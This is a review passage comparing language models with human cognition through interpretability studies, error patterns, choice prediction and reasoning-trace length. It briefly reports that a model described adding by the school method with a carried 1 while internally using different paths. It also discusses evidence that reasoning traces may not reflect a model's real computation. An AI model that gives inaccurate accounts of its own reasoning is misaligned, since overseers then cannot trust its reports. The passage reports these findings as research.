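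When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But they found that it had used the same two paths in that conversation. In their view, a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. People can also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking. The people in Sternberg's experiment had no sense of searching their memories.

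The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no explicit arithmetic problem. In one text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before volume 1, gives 1995, and the feature for adding last digits 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This shows that the feature helps to produce the answer, but it doesn't distinguish a column adder from an estimating adder. A column adder would keep the tens digit and print 1998, and an estimating adder would also print 1998 because it is the closest year ending in 8. A better test would be 36 + 57, where the two adders would print different tens digits after such a change.

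People use some of the same information when they add. Most adults have memorized the one-digit sums, as the model seems to have, and can estimate a total without working it out. They also have more than one method, so someone adding 36 and 59 might add 60 to 36 and then subtract 1. But people generally take longer over sums with a carry, which suggests that carrying is a separate step for them, and none of these three studies found such a step in a model. The models seem to differ from people less in the information they use about numbers than in how they combine it. This comparison is loose, though, because none of the studies gave people the same problems or compared the models' errors with human ones.

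### Sentences with a gap

The match is closer for grammar, at least with linguists' theories. In "I wonder who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have fillers and gaps, and in many theories they share an underlying structure.

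Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models treat seven such constructions alike. After "I wonder who the man liked", a model should expect a full stop. After "I wonder if the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him". The researchers looked for a single direction in the activations that controls this expectation. They then changed the activations for the sentence without a filler as follows:

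new activations = *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*) × *a*

Here *b* is the list of activations from the sentence without a filler, *s* is the list from the sentence with one, and *a* is the direction, with a length of 1. The product *b*·*a* measures how far *b* extends along that direction. If *b*·*a* is 1 and *s*·*a* is 5, the intervention adds 4*a* to *b*, which changes *b* only along that direction. A training procedure finds the *a* that best switches the model's prediction from "him" to a full stop.

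Boguraev and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from some constructions works in another. For example, a direction learned from sentences with "who" might be applied to "It was clear that the man liked". If the model then predicts a full stop, as it would after "It was the boy that the man liked", the two constructions share at least part of a mechanism. The researchers found substantial transfer to constructions that had not been used to learn the direction, but much weaker transfer to two control tasks. One control task also had a full stop and "him" as its possible continuations, but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object. The weak transfer to this task shows that the direction was not simply a signal that the sentence is about to end.

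The mechanism is less abstract than the one in most theories. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were living things or both were objects, a distinction that theories of these constructions don't normally include. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences, and worked better again only towards the final verb. Boguraev and colleagues point out that human grammar may be fuzzy in similar ways. The structure of a sentence people have just read influences them more when the next sentence shares some of its words, and the stronger transfer between fillers of the same kind may be a version of this effect.

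Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found similar results when they applied the method to a much smaller model, which had 12 layers and was trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. They studied questions, which are common, and topicalisation, as in "The author, the teacher liked", which is rare. They measured the effect on a logarithmic scale, where 8 means the intervention made the new prediction about 3,000 times as likely relative to the old one.

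| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

So the small model also has a partly shared mechanism, with some parts specific to each construction. After 10 million words of training, the effects were weak, at around 3, although children show some sensitivity to these sentences at about 18 months. Desai and Nair warn that punctuation may have contributed to the scores, since questions end in a different mark from other sentences.

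It is hard to establish how closely any of this matches people. Desai and Nair cite behavioural evidence that adults process different filler-gap constructions in similar ways, but nobody can copy a "filler" signal from one sentence to another in a human brain. The comparison is therefore between a mechanism in a model and a theory about people.

### Attention as memory

One theory holds that readers find the noun that goes with a verb by searching memory for matching features. Under this theory, words that match only partly can interfere with the search, which would explain why people sometimes write "The keys to the cabinet is".

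Attention heads work in a similar way. At each token, a head calculates a list of numbers called a query, and it has another list, called a key, for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for how well they match, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose the query after "The keys to the cabinet" gets a score of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "cabinet". If these were the only two words, the head would take 88% of its information from "keys" and 12% from "cabinet", and the 12% corresponds to interference.

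Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Ryu and Lewis as evidence that this design is closer to models of human working memory than one might have expected. Because the similarity comes from the network's design, it is present at every size and is not a result of scaling. It also covers only part of what models do. In the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, the circuits for subject-verb agreement consist mainly of MLPs and involve little activity in attention heads. These circuits must still use some attention, because only attention can move information from one word to another.

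Induction heads are a second parallel with human memory. If a text mentions "Marlow Bridge" and later repeats "Marlow", an induction head attends to the earlier "Bridge" and makes that word more likely to come next. Similarly, when people recall a list, remembering one word tends to bring back the word that came after it. In 2024 Li Ji-An and colleagues argued that induction heads resemble a well-known model of human episodic memory, the memory for particular events. In that model, recalling an item also brings back the context in which it occurred.

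An induction head may retrieve words by steps like a human reader's, but it can retrieve any word still in the context window, while a reader soon forgets the exact wording. Tigges and colleagues found that most models' induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens of training. At about that point, surprisal from the Pythia models starts to predict reading times less well. The timing may be a coincidence, but a head that retrieves exact wording would make a model's predictions less like a reader's.

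### Whether size changes the steps

Very few studies compare a circuit with a human mechanism at several model sizes. Boguraev and colleagues found similar results in Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they compared the models with linguistic theory, not with data from people. Other researchers have tested only whether circuits stay the same as models grow.

Tigges and colleagues addressed that question most directly, using Pythia models and four simple tasks. The task they studied in detail was completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models produce the right answer, "Mary", in three steps. First, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads then use this to steer attention away from "John". Finally, "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name, while another group lowers the score of the repeated one.

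The same three steps accounted for most of the behaviour in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These steps persisted through training, even as the heads performing them changed. In the smallest of these models, one name-mover head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, but other heads took over and the model could still do the task. Larger models tended to use more components for the same task. There were also small differences, such as a type of head for detecting repeated words that appeared in the larger models but not in the smallest.

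If the steps don't change with scale, they become neither more nor less like human ones. For this task, that favours non-convergence over both convergence and divergence, unless the steps were human-like from the start, which nobody tested. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can already do, so larger models had little need for a different method. They caution that the trend may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

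Arithmetic is a harder task, but the evidence there also suggests that models use the same method as they get larger and train longer. Nikankin and colleagues found the bag of heuristics in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced and no general algorithm that later replaced them. At every stage they tested, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. However, these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

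Anthropic's work on translation provides some evidence that larger models rely more on general mechanisms. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the main steps used features shared by all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from a different prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language. Replacing "small" with "hot" also worked, although some of these interventions had to be unnaturally strong. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. Because this compares only two models, it can't show whether size or some other difference between them was responsible. Sharing more features also makes a model's method more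 general, but not necessarily more human.

Models can replace a crude method with a general one. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and, after much more training, abruptly starts to solve new ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that the network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens. The change comes from longer training, not more parameters. The training objective can also matter. Turning "The dog that has barked is hungry" into a question requires moving "is", not the first auxiliary verb, "has". Futrell and Mahowald describe older networks that learned the wrong rule, based on word order, and later models that learned the right one from the same data when trained with a different objective.

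Beckmann and Queloz argue that a large model contains a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised phrases to compact general rules, and uses them in parallel, so we should not expect the general rules to cleanly replace the rest. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board, but it learned to track which squares each player holds. When researchers changed its record of a single disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Yet Nikankin and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that the model relies on many separate heuristics to predict legal moves, so a sophisticated representation can evidently exist alongside crude rules.

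Beckmann and Queloz see this parallel use of different mechanisms as a difference between models and people. People also mix memorised facts with general methods, for example when they add in columns using sums they learned by heart. But a person usually works through one method at a time, while a model can run several at once and combine their results. A larger model has room for more mechanisms, so it could gain a human-like one without losing the others. Researchers who found that mechanism would still have to test how much it contributes to any particular answer.

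## Whether better models make human errors and choices

The most capable models are closed, so outside researchers have to compare them with people by their behaviour, and mistakes are the most useful behaviour to compare. On some tests, larger models made more of the mistakes people make, but newer models with heavier post-training avoided most of them. Post-training also sometimes improves a model's predictions of people's choices, but often makes them worse.

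### Why errors reveal more than successes

Like the two adding machines, systems with different methods agree whenever both are right, so their mistakes reveal more about how they work.

Suppose a person and a model each get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on about 49 questions and both wrong on about 9, which makes 58 matching answers. Only agreement above that level suggests a similarity:

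corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If a model and a person give matching answers to 79 of 100 questions, and 58 matches would be expected by chance, their corrected agreement is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. If both get 98 right instead, they should agree on about 96 questions even if their errors are unrelated. Raw agreement with people therefore tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, while fewer errors remain from which to infer its method.

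*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that GPT-4 gave human-like responses 73.3% of the time, the most of any model tested, but that count included correct answers reached by sound reasoning. No model made typical human mistakes in more than 21.7% of its responses, and most of the models' wrong answers were not mistakes people typically make.

A model can also make the same errors as people without working like a human mind, because some problems are hard for almost any method and because its training text contains many human mistakes that it can reproduce. The most informative errors depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether an argument's conclusion is believable.

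### Logic and belief

Suppose all students read, and some readers write essays. Many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. It doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several models on newly written reasoning problems. Both tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. Problems that people got wrong also tended to be harder for the models, even among problems with the same kind of content. Larger models were more accurate, but not necessarily less swayed by believable conclusions.

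The errors matched less well on the Wason selection task. In this task, people see cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and have to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They should turn over D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but they tend to choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less often than people did, but more often picked a card like F, which can't break the rule. The difference shrank in some cases when Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers differently, so it is only moderate evidence that models use a different method from people.

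Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effects. Models may have copied people's faulty inferences from the training text, or models and people may both have learned to rely on belief because believable conclusions are usually true. The first explanation requires only that their outputs be similar. Under the second, models and people make the same mistakes for the same reason, though they could still use different algorithms.

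*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared four sizes of the base model PaLM 2 with 139 people on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises. The models were prompted to reason step by step. When a syllogism had a valid conclusion, people found one about half the time. The two largest models did better, at up to about 75%, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

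Yet the larger models were somewhat more prone to certain human fallacies. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, although an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but people gave that answer only 3% of the time.

Eisape and colleagues looked for more cases like this, in which people are wrong but unusually consistent. They measured consistency by entropy:

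entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers that each conclusion received. With base-2 logarithms, answers spread evenly over eight conclusions have an entropy of 3 bits, and identical answers have an entropy of 0. Low entropy usually goes with high accuracy, so a problem with low entropy and low accuracy stands out as a fallacy. The three clearest human fallacies also stood out in the models' answers, and larger models matched humans more closely across all the problems.

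These comparisons cover only 27 of the 64 possible syllogisms. The other 37 have no valid conclusion, and the models almost never gave the correct answer, "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give it too, but much less so.

Eisape and colleagues also used errors to study the reasoning process. They created 923 simulated reasoners by varying the settings of mReasoner, a program based on the theory that people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises, draw a conclusion and sometimes search for a counterexample. Larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those of simulated reasoners that searched harder for counterexamples, even when the analysis counted only wrong answers. This is suggestive, but it assumes that models reason in one of the ways that mReasoner can. A model that used a completely different method would still resemble some of the simulated reasoners more than others.

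### Trick questions

Some human errors first became more common in models and then nearly vanished. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. The table shows the results on 150 such problems:

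| | Correct | Tempting answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. The larger GPT-3 models fell into the trap more often than people did, and the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. Scaling therefore seems to make models err more like people if the comparison stops at GPT-3, but less like people if it covers only GPT-3 and ChatGPT-4.

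An earlier version of the study, Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), suggests how GPT-3 went wrong. In one problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. GPT-3 answered that the cooker costs $160, but the right answer is $80. Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" from such problems, so that the processor simply costs $40 and $160 is correct. GPT-3 got all the reworded problems right. It had apparently been solving this easier problem in the original version too, which is also how psychologists explain the human mistake. Loosely described, GPT-3 and people may have used the same shortcut.

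ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but this explains only part of its success. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% right and gave the tempting answer only 10% of the time. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra raised its accuracy from 5% to 28%, but many of its remaining answers were wrong in new ways. The ChatGPT models had different post-training from GPT-3, and OpenAI has published too little to show whether post-training, size or training data caused the improvement.

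Models can lose some human biases while keeping others. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat a human control group on the Wason task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. The same models still showed signs of availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind.

### Errors that people seldom make

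Models also make mistakes that come from their training task. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and others predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unlikely words, but the models of the time did much better on ordinary sentences.

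A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than the older models on rare versions of tasks, such as making acronyms from the second letter of each word, which it did almost perfectly. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had reduced the effect of probability but had not removed it.

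Current models are far more capable than o1-preview and may solve nearly all the original problems, but that alone wouldn't show that the effect has gone. o1-preview scored about equally well on common and rare versions of some tasks, but when McCoy and colleagues made two of those tasks harder, it did better on the common versions. People may also find sensible messages easier to decode, since context helps them catch slips. Researchers would need to test people on the same ciphers to know how unusual the models' pattern is.

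Models and people also tend to misunderstand implied meaning in different ways. *PILAPS* (2026) tests understanding of implied meaning in English and Chinese. A literal misreading would be to take "lovely weather" as praise when the speaker is standing in a storm. On ironic remarks in longer Chinese dialogues, 76% of the errors made by eight models were literal readings, compared with 15% of people's errors. In English, the gap was much smaller, with 54% for models and 45% for people. The human percentages for Chinese irony are all multiples of five, which suggests they may come from only about 20 errors.

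### Everyday reasoning

If people and a model share a pattern of errors, researchers can look inside the model for the cause. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 433 short problems about everyday events to people and 46 models. In one, soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often answered that it gets warmer.

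The 142 people were right 71% of the time on average, and carelessness doesn't fully explain their mistakes. In a second group, people who got a problem wrong the first time had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong the second time as people who had got it right.

Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, matched people best. Its average scores on 22 groups of problems correlated with people's at 0.89. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% of the problems right but matched people less well because they avoided common human mistakes. On the trick questions, too, the most accurate models were not the most human-like.

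Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both reason by matching patterns. On this view, both respond to a whole situation, including details that shouldn't matter, instead of first reducing it to an abstract rule. In one comparison, 79% of people recognised that coffee on a table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. The models were also sensitive to such substitutions, though across these variants the correlation between Gemma 4 12B and people was only 0.40.

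To find the cause inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan altered either the relation in a problem, which changes the right answer, or the content, which doesn't. For example, if a painting is north of Ali, "north" can be changed to "south", or "painting" to "mountain". Using activation patching on one attention head at a time, they found that some heads were more sensitive to the content and others to the abstract relation.

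Disabling the content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the models' similarity to people, while disabling the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than disabling random heads did. This result held across the 15 models analysed. It is causal evidence that sensitivity to content produces the human-like errors, at least in the models.

However, disabling the content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost similarity may come from general damage. The evidence about people is also indirect, because Studdiford and Lupyan had only people's answers to compare. People may assume that a question mentions the stove for a reason, and so picture the stew on it. Someone who misread the question this way could still be using an abstract model of how heat works.

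### Predicting what people will choose

When people bargain or gamble, there is often no single right answer, so researchers test whether a model can predict what a person will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions of the same models. They gave each model a record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, then converted its probabilities for the next word into a prediction:

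predicted chance of accepting = *p*(accept) / [*p*(accept) + *p*(reject)]

They calculated how closely these predictions correlated with people's real decisions. The table shows how many times each version predicted better, leaving out pairs with unreliable or very poor predictions:

| Decisions | Base version better | Post-trained version better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
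| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Simple two-player games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-player games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's decisions better than post-trained models in games with several rounds, but worse when people made a single decision. The same contrast appeared within bargaining games, where post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. The base models' advantage in correlation in bargaining also grew with size, from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

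Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between how people should act and how they do. Economists often use the Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, as a standard for rational play. In games played once, people's choices followed the equilibrium fairly well, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than base models' were. Over several rounds, people start to punish bad behaviour and return favours, and post-trained models predict this less well.

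The mathematics of a common form of post-training suggests how this could happen. Developers reward replies that human raters like, and penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. Under this rule, the best possible probabilities are:

*p*(after) ∝ *p*(before) × *e*^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the reward for a reply and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a person will accept a mean offer and a 40% chance that they will spitefully reject it. If "accept" earns a reward of 1, "reject" earns 0 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight of "accept" by *e*², or about 7.4. The probabilities become 92% and 8%, so the model now greatly underestimates spite. Raters don't normally score moves in bargaining games, so in practice any such effect would have to carry over from their general liking for fair and cooperative replies.

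Post-trained models succeed on single decisions, which is evidence against the idea that post-training simply damages a model. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the model keeps what it has learned about people but expresses it differently. If so, its choices could become less human-like without much change to the representations behind them. But the researchers measured only output probabilities. Base models may also do better partly because they are good at continuing a record, which after several rounds contains examples of how that particular person plays.

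The result fits the earlier finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training made models worse at predicting responses in psychology experiments. Instruction tuning also made models worse at predicting reading times, though the evidence for brain scores was mixed.

### The same purchase for different reasons

Even when a model makes the same choice as a person, it may weigh the options differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with a theory of how people shop. According to the theory, shoppers value a product by:

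value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

The two weights depend on context. People see jam as a treat in a farm shop and as a staple in a convenience store, so they care more about quality and less about price in the farm shop.

Suppose a fancy jam scores 20 points higher on quality than a plain one and costs $3 more. In a convenience store, a shopper gives quality a weight of 0.1 and price a weight of 1, so the fancy jam's relative value is 2 − 3 = −1 and the shopper buys the plain one. In a farm shop, the weights change to 0.15 and 0.5, so the relative value is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the shopper buys the fancy one. A machine could make the same two choices by keeping the convenience-store weights and adding 2.5 to the value of fancy products whenever the text mentions a farm shop. But if the price difference rises to $5, the shopper in the farm shop still buys the fancy jam (3 − 2.5 = 0.5), while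 the machine switches to the plain one (2 − 5 + 2.5 = −0.5).

Sun and colleagues gave 12 models similar choices with varying prices and qualities. Every model chose the premium product more often when the context suggested a treat than when it suggested a practical purchase, on average more than twice as often. But only 26% of the combinations of model and context type showed both predicted changes in weights, while 62% showed one and 12% showed neither.

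The models' choices therefore looked human, but the way they weighed price and quality mostly did not. Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people use different decision mechanisms. Their conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because they took its predictions from earlier research and didn't give the same questions to a human group.

Size had no consistent effect on how strongly context influenced choices. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to context as the 4-billion-parameter one, but the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. When the Qwen models reasoned first, all four sizes showed the human pattern of weights, but only if the context was close to an explicit instruction about what to focus on. Sun and colleagues cite several papers, including *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*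 (2025), that found models often diverge from people in economic settings.

### Centaur

Centaur, which predicted people's choices in 160 experiments, is among the models that best match people's outputs, but that match isn't enough to establish a shared mechanism. Its further training rewarded it for predicting what people did, whereas ordinary post-training often rewards replies that people like. Post-training can therefore make outputs more or less human-like, depending on what developers train the model to do.

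Centaur's developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but according to Orr and colleagues, the developers toned this down in the published paper. They still claimed that Centaur was the first model to meet most of 12 criteria derived from the work of the cognitive scientist Allen Newell. Orr and colleagues judged that it met only three, one of them tentatively. Centaur's parameters don't change after training, so it can't gain lasting skills or memories from experience as people do. It also doesn't predict how long a mental process should take.

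Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur did not do the same tasks as the people whose choices it predicts. In a go/no-go experiment, people press a button quickly when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. Centaur's data include about 150,000 trials of this task from 463 people, but Centaur reads each trial as text. Its developers had not given people the text version, so a match between Centaur's choices and people's could reflect how the developers wrote the descriptions as well as how people decide.

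Centaur's developers also claimed that its activations matched brain data better than any other current model's. Orr and colleagues call this a serious overreach, because the relation between the activations and the brain data is speculative and nobody has shown which parts of Centaur correspond to which brain systems. The objection is reasonable and applies to other brain scores too.

Orr and colleagues' argument about Centaur's size is weaker. Centaur has 70 billion parameters, or 7,000 for every choice in its data. They put the ratio at 14 million to 1 when measured in bits, but 16 bits per parameter and at most 5 bits per choice give only about 22,000 to 1. The parameters also store what the model learned from a huge body of text before it was trained on the experiments. A large ratio therefore doesn't show that Centaur merely memorised people's choices, especially if it can predict the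 choices of people who weren't in its training data.

Causal interventions would better test whether Centaur's steps are human-like. In some gambling experiments, for instance, psychologists think people estimate each option's value and adjust that estimate after every win or loss. Researchers could look for such estimates in Centaur's activations, raise one, and check whether Centaur's later choices change as the theory predicts.

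## Reasoning models and human thinking time

Centaur and ordinary language models have no thinking time to compare with a person's, but a reasoning model writes a trace that might be 50 tokens long for one question and 5,000 for another. If trace length is a fair counterpart to thinking time, researchers can check whether the questions that take people longer also produce longer traces.

### Seven kinds of problem

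In the main study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the same problems from seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one in digits and one in words. The others were syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about everyday events, and ARC, in which people work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers timed the people but counted the tokens in the model's reasoning traces, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

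*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to have longer reasoning traces, with an average correlation of 0.57. Across tasks, the correlation between average response time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic had the shortest response times and traces, and ARC had the longest.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.97 across only seven points is compatible with a true value as low as 0.8. The tasks also differ in obvious ways, since a set of coloured grids takes longer to look at and describe than "7 + 5". The comparison within tasks is a more demanding test.

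De Varda and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and number of parameters as R1 but not its heavy reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. V3 writes no separate trace, so the length of its whole output is used instead. For the ARC problems, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports correlations with human response times of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models, including R1, and −0.05 for V3. Because R1 and V3 are the same size, parameter count can't explain the difference between them, which suggests that a better training recipe can bring a model closer to people without making it bigger. The recipe was designed to get more answers right, not to make the model more like people, so the result is the kind of convergence that the contravariance principle predicts. But this is only one task, and V3 solved just 4.5% of its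 problems, so the difference may partly reflect V3's poor performance.

### A bird and a car

The study drew three critical letters in the same journal, *PNAS*, in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In the first, as Hu and Wang recount it, Marin Dujmović compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car to show that the performance of two systems can be correlated even if they work in completely different ways. Both need longer for longer journeys, so their travel times over many trips would correlate closely, although the bird flaps its wings and the car burns petrol.

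De Varda and colleagues replied that the match between model effort and human thinking time is an empirical fact that needs explaining, whatever the mechanism. They place the match at what they call the rational level, not at the level of algorithms. On this view, both models and people have learned to use more effort where a problem requires it, and hard problems require more effort from almost any system.

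The reply is reasonable, but it concedes most of what matters to the dispute about mechanisms. People and models could be slower on the same problems for different reasons. Finding something that slows only one of them would help reveal the difference, just as a closed road delays a car but not a bird. The later studies are most useful where they look for such a factor.

### Removing or lengthening the trace

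In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trace affects accuracy. They ran six of the tasks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high reasoning effort and with the trace removed. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. On 12 sums, the model wrote about as many tokens for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, though people took longer over the two-digit ones.

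Vankov and colleagues argue that if trace length reflected human-like reasoning, longer traces should have improved the model's answers and shorter ones should have harmed them. The first half is weak, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't improve much. Wang left arithmetic out of the later analysis because every reasoning model was close to perfect at it. The second half is harder to rebut. If a model still gets a problem right with no trace, it can solve the problem in its layers, as earlier models did with sums. The length of the trace then reflects the model's tendency to write rather than how much computation the problem needs. People do something similar when they check a sum they have already got right.

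De Varda and colleagues reply that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect the main sources of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang add that the puzzling traces on trivial sums may be a floor effect, since even the easiest problem needs a few tokens.

Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on six of the tasks at all three effort settings. The match with human response times was almost identical at each setting, which they take as a sign that it is more than a coincidence. However, the setting hardly changed the traces. On arithmetic, their average length was about the same at high effort as at low effort, so little change in the correlation would be expected. Hu and Wang acknowledge that the setting limits how long the traces can be but doesn't directly control their length, and their statistical test of whether it affected the match was inconclusive.

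### Carrying on paper

Their analysis of sums is more informative because it compares problems that differ in one respect. They checked whether models wrote more when a sum had three numbers instead of two, two-digit numbers instead of one-digit ones, subtraction instead of addition, or a carry. Models wrote a longer trace for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are 16 comparisons repeated at three nearly equivalent settings, but in 15 of the 16, the harder version had the longer trace at all three settings.

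Carrying is the most interesting case because it distinguishes adding column by column from estimating. People took reliably longer over sums with a carry when the numbers were in digits ("36 + 57") but not when they were in words. The 120-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern at every setting. The 20-billion-parameter model did not show a reliable carry effect even with digits. Hu and Wang conclude that the match with people improves with scale, and that a model that just wrote more about anything that looked difficult would not produce such a specific pattern.

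This is some of the better evidence that size matters, though it comes from only two models. Finding a significant effect in one model but not the other also doesn't show that the two differ, because the effect in the smaller model may have narrowly missed significance.

The carry effect contrasts with what researchers found inside models that add without writing out their reasoning, where no step corresponded to a carry. The difference may arise because a reasoning model writes out the school method, which its training text describes many times, and so needs more words when there is something to carry. The model would then use the same algorithm as people in its written steps but not in its layers. Hu and Wang counted tokens but didn't analyse what the extra ones were for, so their data can't confirm this.

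### What the trace records

Yueqing Hu, who later wrote the effort study with Wang, sent the third letter. Hu doubted that traces record the computation that produces the answer. They might instead influence what the model writes next without describing how it solves the problem. Claude's false account of carrying the one is one reason for this doubt. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) also cites work in which meaningless filler tokens helped models on some tasks about as much as a real trace would.

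De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace's length can be informative even if the trace isn't faithful. People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too, but psychologists still learn a lot from how long that thinking takes. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in a more abstract form. That defence works for length as a measure of difficulty, but it also means that nobody can use the steps in a trace as evidence that the model takes those steps.

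Vankov and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the match. Developers train reasoning models on examples in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions, so a model may just reproduce the lengths it has seen. Hu and Wang describe an experiment that gives a reason to doubt this. Hu and others trained student models to copy the traces of reasoning models that had learned by reinforcement. The students' traces still looked like extended reasoning, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, down from 0.64 for the original models. If copying were enough to produce the match, the students' correlation should have stayed closer to the original.

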